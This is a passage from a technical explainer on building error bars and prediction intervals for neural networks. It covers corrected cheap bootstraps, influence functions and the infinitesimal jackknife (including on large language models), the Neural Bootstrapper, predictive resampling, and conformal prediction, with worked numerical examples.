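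Lam combined small subsets with the cheap bootstrap, so that fewer refits are needed and each is smaller. In a linear regression with 100,000 observations, the cheap bag of little bootstraps had 95% coverage using subsets of 1,000 observations and five resamples, compared with 69% for the standard version with one subset and the same five resamples.

### Cancelling the training randomness

Huang, Lam and Zhang combined these low-compute methods with a way of removing training randomness from each prediction. This requires one additional network, whereas an ensemble reduces the randomness only gradually as it grows.

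Their correction uses the earlier formula for very wide networks, in which training on labels y adds a kernel regression fitted to y − s to the initial random function s(x). Kernel regression is linear in its labels, so this is the same as adding the regression for y and subtracting the regression for s. If K[·] stands for the regression's prediction at the input of interest, the trained network predicts

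s(x) + K[y] − K[s]

The terms s(x) and −K[s] depend on the random start, while K[y] depends only on the data. The correction isolates the random terms:

1. Draw random starting parameters and train a network on the real labels.
2. Return to exactly the same starting parameters and train a second network on the same inputs, with every label replaced by the average output of untrained networks. With a standard way of drawing the parameters, this average is 0.
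3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first. If the average in step 2 is not 0, add it back.

With labels of 0, the second network predicts s(x) − K[s], which is the random part of the first prediction. Suppose K[y] is 1.5 and a particular start gives s(x) = 0.3 and K[s] = 0.2. The first network predicts 1.6, the second predicts 0.1, and the difference is 1.5. If another start gives s(x) = −0.4 and K[s] = −0.1, the predictions are 1.2 and −0.3, and the difference is again 1.5.

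A network trained to output 0 still outputs nonzero values for some inputs. Training stops at a solution close to the starting parameters, so part of the initial random function remains, as it does in the first network.

The corrected prediction equals the average of infinitely many networks trained from different starts. Measurements on artificial data support this. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the average squared error, in units of 0.0001, was 31.6 for a single network and 7.4 for the corrected prediction. If the correction removes all the training randomness, the difference of 24.2 is the variance due to training. Ensembles of two and five networks should then have errors of 7.4 + 24.2/2 = 19.5 and 7.4 + 24.2/5 = 12.3. The measured errors were 19.1 and 12.0. The corrected prediction, which took two training runs, was therefore more accurate than an ensemble of five networks.

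### From corrected predictions to intervals

To obtain an interval, Huang and colleagues replace the ordinary prediction with the corrected one in either batching or the cheap bootstrap. Each corrected prediction takes two training runs. Batching with two batches therefore takes four runs, as does the cheap bootstrap with one resample, since it also uses a prediction from the original data set.

This is the source of their claim that four trained networks suffice. The claim is correct for coverage, but with four networks both versions use the t distribution with one degree of freedom, so the average interval is more than five times as wide as one with a known standard error. Their experiments used four batches (eight runs, each on a quarter of the data) and four resamples (ten runs on full-size data sets). If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the batch version takes as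 much computation as two full runs and the resampling version as much as ten.

An analyst with ten runs could also skip the correction, train one ordinary network on the original data and nine on resamples, and use Lam's second method for random training. In the flat-price example, where the standard deviation is 4,000 euros from the data and 3,000 from training, this gives an average interval of plus or minus 11,200 euros if the training noise is normal. The corrected cheap bootstrap gives 10,400, so the gain is small. If the standard deviation from training were 8,000 euros, the uncorrected interval would grow to 20,000 and the corrected one would stay at 10,400. The correction therefore helps most where the random start has the largest effect, and it also improves the prediction itself.

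### How often the intervals contained the truth

The main test used artificial data with 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs and 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 examples. The true function was the sum of the sines of the inputs. For each of the 16 combinations, Huang and colleagues ran the coverage test described earlier, with 100 data sets and a single test input. They repeated the test with a second function, the sum of x sin(x) over the inputs. For each function, the table gives the lowest and highest coverage among the 16 combinations.

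They also adapted three standard data sets, one each on Boston house prices, concrete strength and building energy use. They kept the real inputs, treated the recorded outcome at a test point as the truth and added fresh artificial noise to the training labels 40 times. The last row covers 15 such test points.

| Data | Corrected batching | Corrected cheap bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sines | 95–99% | 97–100% | 86–99% |
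| Sum of x sin(x) | 94–100% | 94–100% | 85–99% |
| Boston, concrete, energy | 97.5–100% | 92.5–100% | 67.5–90% |

The intended coverage was 95%. The corrected methods rarely fell short of that by more than chance would explain, and many of their intervals were wider than necessary. Dropout did worse, even though the researchers had adjusted it to give intervals about as wide as their own or wider.

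Coverage was good, but the large-sample formulas did not describe the interval widths for these networks accurately. With four batches and four resamples, the cheap bootstrap intervals should be 11% narrower than the batching intervals. They were 25% to 56% wider in the first test and about three to five times as wide in the second. Huang and colleagues recommend batching for large data sets because its intervals are narrower and training takes less time. They recommend the cheap bootstrap for small data sets, where splitting the data makes the results less stable.

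The artificial problems were also easy. All inputs lay between 0 and 0.2, where a sine differs from a straight line by less than 1%, and the only test input was at the centre of this range. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. One direct measurement of the outcome at the test input would have given a 95% interval 0.004 wide, while the batching intervals in the first test were between 0.015 and 0.107 wide. Nearly all the uncertainty must have come from which inputs were in the training set and how the networks filled the gaps between them. The results therefore provide little evidence about data in which noise is the main problem.

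The networks were also unusual. Each hidden layer had 32 neurons per training example, or 32,768 for the largest data sets, and every training step used all the data. The researchers limited training time to keep the parameters close to their starting values, where the wide-network formula holds. Networks in ordinary use are narrower relative to their data and train on small random batches, and their parameters move further from their starting values. Their predictions are then no longer linear in the labels, and the second network may not reproduce the random part of the first. The method also covers only regression with squared error, and Huang and colleagues leave classification to future work.

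### Related work on noise, bias and coverage

*Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) extends the same wide-network theory to data with substantial noise. Its method trains a small number of additional predictors to estimate the model uncertainty of a Bayesian version of the network. The evidence so far comes from artificial regression problems.

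The cheap bootstrap shares assumptions with the ordinary one. In simulations with 10,000 observations, *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) found that a simple bootstrap of neural networks gave bands with coverage well above the intended level in every setting. An ensemble-based bootstrap gave narrower bands with coverage reasonably close to that level. If resampled networks vary too much, D is too large, and a cheap bootstrap without a correction for training randomness also has coverage that is too high.

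Bias is harder to deal with. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) compared several bootstrap methods for networks, using 1,000 to 2,500 bootstrap samples. Its own method, which explicitly allows for the bias of the network's estimate, had better coverage and shorter intervals than the others. Refitting five times instead of thousands would save almost all of that computation, but the interval would still be centred on a biased prediction.

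## Approximating resampling without retraining

Even four training runs are too many for a model that takes months to train once. The infinitesimal jackknife needs only the finished model. It calculates how the fitted parameters would change if each training example counted slightly more or less, then extrapolates from those changes to estimate the parameters that whole resamples would produce.

### Resamples as weights

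A resample is the original data with a weight on each example. An example that occurs twice has a weight of 2, and an omitted one has a weight of 0. In the original data, every weight is 1. Training on weighted data minimises the weighted sum of the losses, and at the minimum the slopes cancel:

Σ wᵢgᵢ(θ) = 0

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter. A small change in wᵢ upsets this balance, and the parameters move until it is restored. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Differentiating the equation gives

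dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ

Statisticians call this derivative an influence function. Multiplying it by the slope of a prediction with respect to the parameters gives Uᵢ, the change in the prediction per unit of extra weight on example i. The prediction after refitting to a resample is then approximately

original prediction + Σ (wᵢ − 1)Uᵢ

The calculation takes one gradient per example and one inverse Hessian, the same matrix that the Laplace approximation uses. The analyst does not even have to draw resamples. In a bootstrap, each weight has a variance of 1 − 1/n and each pair of weights has a covariance of −1/n. Because the gradients add up to 0 at the minimum, so do the Uᵢ, and the variance of the approximate prediction is simply

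Σ Uᵢ²

This is the infinitesimal jackknife variance. For example, the mean of 2, 4, 4, 7 and 13 is 6, which minimizes the sum of half the squared errors. With this loss, the gradients at the mean are 4, 2, 2, −1 and −7, and the Hessian is 5, so the Uᵢ are −0.8, −0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.4. Their squares add up to 2.96, which gives a standard error of 1.72, exactly the bootstrap value. The approximation is also exact for each resample. The resample 13, 4, 2, 13, 4 has one extra 13 and no 7, so the formula gives 6 + 1.4 − 0.2 = 7.2, which is the resample's mean.

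The approximation is not exact for the ordinary jackknife. When the 13 is left out, it gives 6 − 1.4 = 4.6, but the mean of the other four numbers is 4.25. A weighted mean is linear in the weights only if their total stays the same, as it does in a bootstrap resample.

### Linearisation returns

The shortcut replaces refitting with a linear approximation, which resampling was meant to avoid. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* that, with bootstrap weights, the shortcut's variance is equivalent to the ordinary delta method's. The shortcut therefore gives a standard error of 0 wherever the slope is 0, as with the power meter, even if refitting would give varying estimates.

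The formula is also the "sandwich" estimator that Tibshirani compared with the bootstrap on neural networks. In linear regression, Uᵢ for a coefficient is proportional to the residual of observation i. With many coefficients, the infinitesimal jackknife therefore understates the variance about as much as the residual bootstrap does. An analyst who used it in place of the pairs bootstrap to save computation would then get an interval that is too narrow instead of too wide.

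With squared error, a network that fits every label exactly has gradients of 0, so its prediction appears not to vary with the training data, as also happens with the residual bootstrap.

### Guarantees for smaller models

Giordano and colleagues proved a limit on the shortcut's error, meaning its difference from real refitting. Let δ be the most that reweighting can change the average gradient or Hessian at any allowed parameter values. If δ is small enough, the error is at most a constant times δ². For bootstrap resamples of a model of fixed size, δ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The change that resampling causes in the fitted parameters shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of that change as the data grow.

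The theorem requires a smooth loss and a Hessian that is invertible at every allowed parameter value. It also compares the shortcut only with refitting, so it does not guarantee coverage where the bootstrap itself fails.

In their largest test, the researchers grouped 1,000 mouse genes by how the genes' activity changed after an influenza infection. The model had about 39,000 parameters, and the researchers left out time points to choose how smooth its curves should be. The first fit took 42 seconds and computing the Hessian took about 360, but each approximate refit after that was almost instantaneous. A few real refits took about as long as computing the Hessian, and many took up to ten times as long. Using the Hessian was feasible only because most of its 1.5 billion entries were 0. Inverting a full matrix of that size would have taken too much computation.

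How closely the shortcut matched real refitting also depended on the optimiser. Methods that use only gradients, the kind used to train nearly all neural networks, often stopped where the gradients were still fairly large, and the shortcut worked poorly there.

Adding more terms of the Taylor series could recover some of the curvature. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) derives error bounds for these higher-order approximations, and *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) uses higher-order influence functions to build intervals for neural network predictions. The second method has theoretical guarantees but is limited to relatively small networks or data sets.

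### What breaks in deep networks

The loss of a deep network has several minima. The derivative follows only the minimum that training happened to reach, so at best it predicts what would happen if training continued from the finished parameters on slightly different data.

Many directions around a minimum are flat or nearly flat, so the Hessian has no usable inverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every diagonal entry. Along a direction with curvature h and gradient g, the parameters then move by g/(h + λ) instead of g/h. If h equals λ, the movement is half as large and contributes a quarter as much to the variance. The width of the interval therefore depends on λ, as it depends on the prior in the Laplace approximation.

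Finally, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. If the loss is quadratic and the learning rate is η, the parameters' response to a change in one example's weight after t steps is

(g/h) × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)

With ηh = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 63% of g/h, the value used by the influence function. Unfinished training also makes the approximation hard to test, because further training changes the predictions no matter which example is left out.

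*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each of these problems contributes to the mismatch with retraining, along with the errors from linearisation and approximate inversion of the Hessian. On tasks ranging from regression to language modelling, multiple minima, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. Linearisation and approximate inversion contributed much less, usually by at least a factor of ten.

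That result is less reassuring for the bootstrap, because most of these experiments removed a single example, whereas a bootstrap resample omits about 37% of the examples. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply.

### Tests against retraining

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test example when one training example is removed. Its first experiments used networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay but 0.51 without it. In another comparison, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

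Results on images of handwritten digits varied even more. For the 40 most influential training examples and the test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for the much larger ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results there were unreliable. Training the original network for two more passes on all the images changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

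Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate a different target from retraining, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF starts from the trained network and raises the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes in the parameters and in the predictions for the training data. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and each target for networks trained on handwritten digits.

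| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so a correlation has a standard uncertainty of about 0.2 when there is no relationship. Most of the correlations for retraining are therefore compatible with 0, while those for the PBRF clearly are not. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but calculating an error bar requires the effect of retraining.

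Correlation ignores scale, so even a perfect correlation would not validate an error bar. If every estimated influence were half its true size, the correlation would be 1, but the standard uncertainty would be half what it should be.

### Large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with Kronecker blocks, as in the Laplace approximation, and included only some of the parameters in each layer. On small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, their estimates matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower standard method did. They did not compare the estimates with retraining, which would have required too much computation, and they leave open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

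Grosse and colleagues also found that a few training texts had far more influence than the rest, which makes a variance harder to calculate. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the texts they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. For three outputs of the largest model, the distribution that best fitted the highest influences has an infinite standard deviation. The infinitesimal jackknife adds up squared influences, so a few texts could make up most of the sum. Grosse and colleagues could scan only part of the training data, and if a sample like theirs missed those texts, the estimated variance could be far too small.

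Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in the approximate inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. They also question how influence is defined, because changing the parameters does not necessarily change the model's behaviour.

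A controlled experiment from November 2026 gave more favourable results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained each model with and without the texts that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those texts. They then checked whether three versions of the method could find those texts. The texts with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The scores cannot provide an error bar, because the researchers rescaled all gradients to the same length, which discards the size of each influence.

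### Differentiating the whole training run

A newer approach fixes the random start and the order of the data, then calculates how a small change in an example's weight would affect every training step. This avoids assuming that training has reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (2025) computes this derivative exactly, while earlier methods approximated it. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks such predictions by retraining from a saved point with the data in the same order.

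The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of a whole resample is a linear approximation. It also describes a single random start, so the analyst has to measure training randomness separately. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results across random starts. In an artificial regression problem, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but greatly increased the spread between runs, an effect that an influence calculated only for the average would have missed. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, differentiating through training gives influence functions in the limit of a very long run, even if the loss has several minima. This helps explain why influence functions sometimes work in deep networks.

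Testing any of these methods properly takes many training runs, because the effect of a single example is small compared with training randomness. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on a small version of GPT-2 with only 1,024 training texts. For each of 50 random starts, the test used one model trained on all the texts and 50 more, each trained with one text left out, for a total of 2,550 runs.

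### Tests of the error bars themselves

Few studies compare the shortcut's uncertainty estimates with those from a real bootstrap. *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (2021) did so for two image classifiers and found a strong linear relationship between the two sets of estimates. The delta method was 4.6 times faster on handwritten digits and 5.9 times faster on the more complex CIFAR-10 photos. On CIFAR-10, however, the agreement varied considerably between runs. The paper attributes this to runs reaching different minima, a source of variance that the delta method misses. The linear relationship also shows only that the two methods tend to agree on which predictions are more uncertain, not that the intervals have the right width.

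*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) uses the shortcut to simulate an ensemble. It draws bootstrap weights, calculates the approximate prediction for each draw and uses the spread of these predictions as a warning score. The score detected inaccurate predictions better than earlier methods that work on an already trained model. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces the draws with a normal distribution, in effect an ensemble of infinitely many approximate models. For statistical intervals, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) reports that the method performs poorly on neural networks, and cites their nonlinearity, their many parameters and the randomness of training as reasons. The shortcut is therefore better suited to ranking predictions by uncertainty than to giving intervals with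 known coverage.

### Training one network for all resamples

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, train a single network that takes resampling weights as an additional input. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples into S blocks, where S is the number of features that enter the network's last layer.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, draw a random positive weight for each block, as in the Bayesian bootstrap.
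3. Multiply each example's loss by the weight of its block, and multiply the S features by the same S weights.
4. After training, compute the features of a new input once, then run only the last layer with many new sets of weights.

This replaces hundreds of training runs with one and also speeds up prediction. Making 100 predictions for each CIFAR-10 test image took 1.9 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for dropout. Shin and colleagues also measured coverage on a curve-fitting problem with a known answer. Their 95% bands contained the true curve almost 95% of the time across the range of inputs, similar to those from a bootstrap of 1,000 networks. Dropout's coverage sometimes fell below 70%. Measured coverage is stronger evidence than a correlation, but this result comes from a simple problem and a network with three hidden layers.

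The method assumes one network can learn the right output for every set of resampling weights. An earlier design fed these weights into every layer, but it worked less well in deeper networks, so Shin and colleagues apply them only to the last layer. All the simulated resamples therefore share the same earlier layers and random initialization.

The design also contains a hidden linear approximation. If the last layer simply adds up its inputs, the output is a linear function of the weights. With cₛ as the contribution of feature s when all weights are 1, the variance of the output is

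S/(S + 1) × Σ (cₛ − average)²

so a regression network would not even need simulated draws. Unlike the infinitesimal jackknife, the network learns this linear response from the whole range of weights instead of calculating a tangent at one point. But real refitting can respond to the weights in a curved way, which the last layer cannot reproduce. A network that fits every label exactly is again a problem, for the same reason as in the bag of little bootstraps: positive weights do not change which function fits best.

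### Predictive resampling

If an analyst could observe the whole population, its average would no longer be uncertain. Predictive resampling uses a model to fill in the missing observations:

1. Use the model to predict a probability distribution for the next observation, given the data so far.
2. Draw a value from this distribution and add it to the data.
3. Repeat until the data set is much larger than the original, then calculate the quantity of interest.
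4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

The statisticians Fong, Holmes and Walker call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior. With the simplest predictor, each new value is drawn from the values seen so far, all with equal probability. If the data are 2, 4, 4, 7 and 13 and the first draw is 13, another 13 becomes more likely, so each repetition ends with different proportions of the original values. In the long run, these proportions follow the same distribution as the weights in the Bayesian bootstrap, so the standard error of the mean is again 1.57.

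The method needs no retraining if the model accepts data as input. For example, a language model can read examples in its prompt, and a prior-fitted network, trained in advance on many simulated data sets, takes a small data set as input and predicts the next outcome. The model must still run once for each new observation, so 100 repetitions of 1,000 observations take 100,000 runs.

The main assumption is that the model's own draws do not, on average, change its predictions. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The simple predictor satisfies this assumption because the expected mean after another draw is (30 + 6)/6 = 6. If a model's predictions were always 1% above the average of the data so far, extending five observations to 5,000 would raise the average by about 7% without any new data.

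Satisfying this condition does not guarantee that the uncertainty is correct. A model that ignores the added observations satisfies it, because its predictions never change. The average of its draws would then always approach the same value, so the method would give an uncertainty of 0. The width of the interval depends on how strongly the model responds to new data, and an analyst can check the width only by comparing the model's intervals with known answers.

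Predictive resampling also keeps the model's parameters fixed. When a language model estimates an average from 20 examples in a prompt, predictive resampling measures the uncertainty due to having only 20 examples, but not how training the model on different data or from a different random start would change the estimate.

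## Conformal prediction and the coverage it guarantees

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage for any model, including a network with more parameters than observations. Its most common form needs only one training run. The intervals are for future outcomes, not for parameters or averages. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method in the 1990s.

### Split conformal prediction

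Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the split version:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a held-out set of n examples.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Calculate the model's absolute error on each held-out example.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. If α is the acceptable share of misses, such as 0.1, take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
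5. For any new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 held-out sales and a 90% target, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 42,000 euros, the interval for every new flat extends 42,000 euros either side of the predicted price, so a prediction of 310,000 gives an interval from 268,000 to 352,000.

Using n + 1 instead of n matters for small held-out sets. With ten errors and a 90% target, the ninth smallest error would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%, so the method uses the tenth, which gives 10/11, or 91%. With fewer than nine errors, even the largest would give less than 90% coverage, so the interval is infinite.

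The errors must come from examples not used in training, because training errors are usually too small. An analyst who also uses these held-out examples to choose between two models loses the guarantee.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order of the held-out examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy it. For 99 held-out examples, the argument is:

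1. Training used other data, so the model is a fixed function for these 100 examples, and their errors are exchangeable too.
2. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. This happens exactly when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower.
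4. The probability of such a rank is 90/100.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result in the same way. Coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof uses no derivatives, Fisher matrix or parameter count, and it holds for any n. A bad model has the same coverage as a good one but wider intervals.

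### The luck of the held-out set

The 90% is an average over possible held-out sets, and an analyst usually has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent examples without tied scores, coverage varies across held-out sets according to a Beta distribution. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of held-out sets give coverage below 85%. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point takes about 900 examples.

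*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the risk of an unlucky held-out set depends on the distribution's lower tail. Using a larger error as the cutoff reduces that risk. With 99 held-out examples, using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for 97% of held-out sets.

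### Cross-validation and the jackknife+

Split conformal prediction saves computing at the expense of data, because the held-out examples do not help to train the model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, use every example for both purposes by training more models. Let T₋ᵢ(x) be the prediction of a model trained without example i, and let Rᵢ = |yᵢ − T₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| be its error on that example. The jackknife+ interval for a new input x has these ends:

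lower limit = the value at position α(n + 1), rounded down, among the sorted T₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ

upper limit = the value at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, among the sorted T₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ

The plain jackknife uses the same errors but replaces every T₋ᵢ(x) with the prediction of one model trained on all the data. It therefore does not account for how much the prediction for x changes when an example is missing.

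The cross-validation version, CV+, splits the data into K groups and leaves out one group at a time. Each example's error and the matching prediction for x come from the model trained without that example's group, so CV+ needs only K training runs.

The jackknife+ guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α. To see why, suppose we have 99 training examples, one new example and a 90% target. For each pair among these 100 examples, suppose we train a model on the other 98 and compare its errors on the two. If the interval misses the new outcome, the new example must have the larger error in at least 90 of its 99 comparisons.

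We call an example with such a record strange. A strange example loses at most nine comparisons. If there are s strange examples, they have s(s − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves, and each is a loss for one of them. Together they can have at most 9s losses, so s is at most 19. By exchangeability, the probability that the new example is strange is at most 19%.

With a single model, only ten of the 100 errors could be among the ten largest. In the jackknife+, each comparison uses a different model, so the results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and more than ten examples can qualify. Barber and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which coverage is close to 1 − 2α, so no proof can remove the factor of 2. In another artificial case, the plain jackknife has coverage of 0.

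The table compares the methods for 1,000 examples and a 90% target.

| Method | Training runs | Examples used in each run | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, half held out | 1 | 500 | 90% |
| CV+ with 10 groups | 10 | 900 | 78% |
| Jackknife+ | 1,000 | 999 | 80% |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1,000 | 999 | 90% |
| Full conformal | One per new input and candidate outcome | 1,001 | 90% |

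Jackknife-minmax starts from the lowest and highest of the 1,000 predictions, which usually makes its intervals too wide. Full conformal prediction adds the new input and a candidate outcome to the training data, retrains the model, and keeps the candidate if its error is not unusually large. Testing 200 candidate prices for each of 100 flats would take 20,000 training runs.

Actual coverage is usually much closer to 90% than the weaker guarantees suggest. Barber and colleagues proved that the jackknife+ comes close to its target coverage if leaving out one training example rarely changes the prediction for a new case much. They tested an unstable case, least squares with 100 training examples and between 5 and 200 inputs. With 100 inputs, the plain jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%. The jackknife+ stayed near 90%, and its intervals were only slightly wider. Split conformal prediction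 also kept its coverage, but its intervals were widest near 50 inputs because it trained the model on only 50 examples.

They then used 200 training examples from each of three real data sets, on crime rates, blog comments and medical care, and fitted ridge regressions, random forests and small neural networks. Over 20 repetitions, the jackknife+ had coverage very close to 90% throughout. Its intervals were typically the narrowest, followed by those of CV+ with ten groups and then those of split conformal prediction, which were sometimes about as good and sometimes much wider. Holding out data therefore does the most harm when the data set is small for the complexity of the problem.

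*Predictive inference is free with the jackknife+-after-bootstrap* shows how to build a prediction interval from a bootstrap ensemble that has already been trained, without training more models. For each training example, the method uses the models whose resamples omit that example instead of training a new model without it.

### Average coverage and coverage for each input

A method with 90% coverage overall can have very different coverage for different kinds of input. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10,000 euros for ordinary flats and 40,000 for unusual ones, which make up a fifth of sales. A margin of 28,200 euros either side of the prediction gives 90% coverage overall, but 99.5% for ordinary flats and 52% for unusual ones.

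If the analyst can name the groups in advance, they can fix this by taking a separate quantile of the errors in each group. The margins become about 16,400 and 65,800 euros, and the 90% guarantee holds within each group. Each group needs enough held-out examples of its own.

No method can extend this guarantee to every input without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the inputs are continuous, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, for any source of data, must give infinitely long intervals for numerical outcomes at least 90% of the time. The data almost never contain the exact input in question, so they cannot rule out completely different outcomes there. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) notes that smoothness assumptions avoid the problem, but the coverage is then only approximate and improves as the data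 grow.

Locally adaptive methods try to make coverage more even by adjusting the margin to each input. A second model predicts the typical size of the error for each input, and the analyst divides each held-out error by this prediction before taking the quantile. The margin for a new input is the quantile times its predicted error size. If the second model correctly predicts 10,000 and 40,000 euros for the two kinds of flat, the margins are again 16,400 and 65,800. If it is wrong, the average guarantee still holds, but coverage can remain uneven.

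### When new data differ

Exchangeability fails if the new examples come from a different source. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data and used another quarter as the held-out set. Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 90.2% on ordinary test data but fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs.

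The remedy gives each held-out error a weight w(xᵢ), which is how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it is in the old data. The new input x also gets a weight, w(x), and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. The margin q is the smallest error for which errors of that size or less make up at least 90% of the total weight. With the correct weights, average coverage returned to 90.8%.

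Weighting makes coverage more variable because a few errors count heavily. A common estimate of the effective number of held-out examples is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². If half of 100 examples have a weight of 1.8 and the rest have a weight of 0.2, the effective number is 61. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes the weighted method as the standard tool for this problem and shows how to raise its nominal level to protect against held-out sets that happen to give low coverage.

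The weights correct only for a different mix of inputs, such as Oslo having more large flats than Lisbon. They cannot correct for the same flat costing more in Oslo, because the held-out errors contain no information about Oslo prices.

### Evidence from language models

Conformal prediction also works for multiple-choice answers. The error is a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and the result is a set of answers instead of an interval. When calibration and test conditions match, coverage usually meets the target. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026), the coverage of the proposed method for multi-step reasoning closely followed the target at every level tested.

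Conditions can fail to match even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the numerical precision of the model's parameters and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. Operators often change both settings. The study tested eight small models under 12 combinations of settings, with a 90% coverage target.

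The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with 4-bit parameters and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the held-out scores came from the same settings and 63.9% when they came from the other 11 combinations of settings. With the worst combination for each model, coverage averaged 50.8%.

Changing the temperature can cause this. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cutoff calculated from held-out scores is 0.25, so the set contains the first two. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The second answer now falls below the cutoff, although the model still ranks it second.

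The size of the effect was hard to predict. On a benchmark of phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, while on a text-classification benchmark it ranged from 80% to 95% depending on the model. Using the most cautious cutoff from all 12 combinations restored coverage in nearly every case but made the answer sets larger.

New subject matter is harder to correct for, because no one can reliably estimate how common each possible prompt is. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into several hundred numbers that represent its meaning, train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, and calculate the weights from the classifier's output. An unfamiliar prompt can get more than 10% of the total weight, in which case a 90% set must include every possible answer. They therefore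 replace that prompt's weight with the largest weight in the held-out set. On the MMLU benchmark, this gave more reliable coverage than the unweighted method, especially when the subjects differed greatly.

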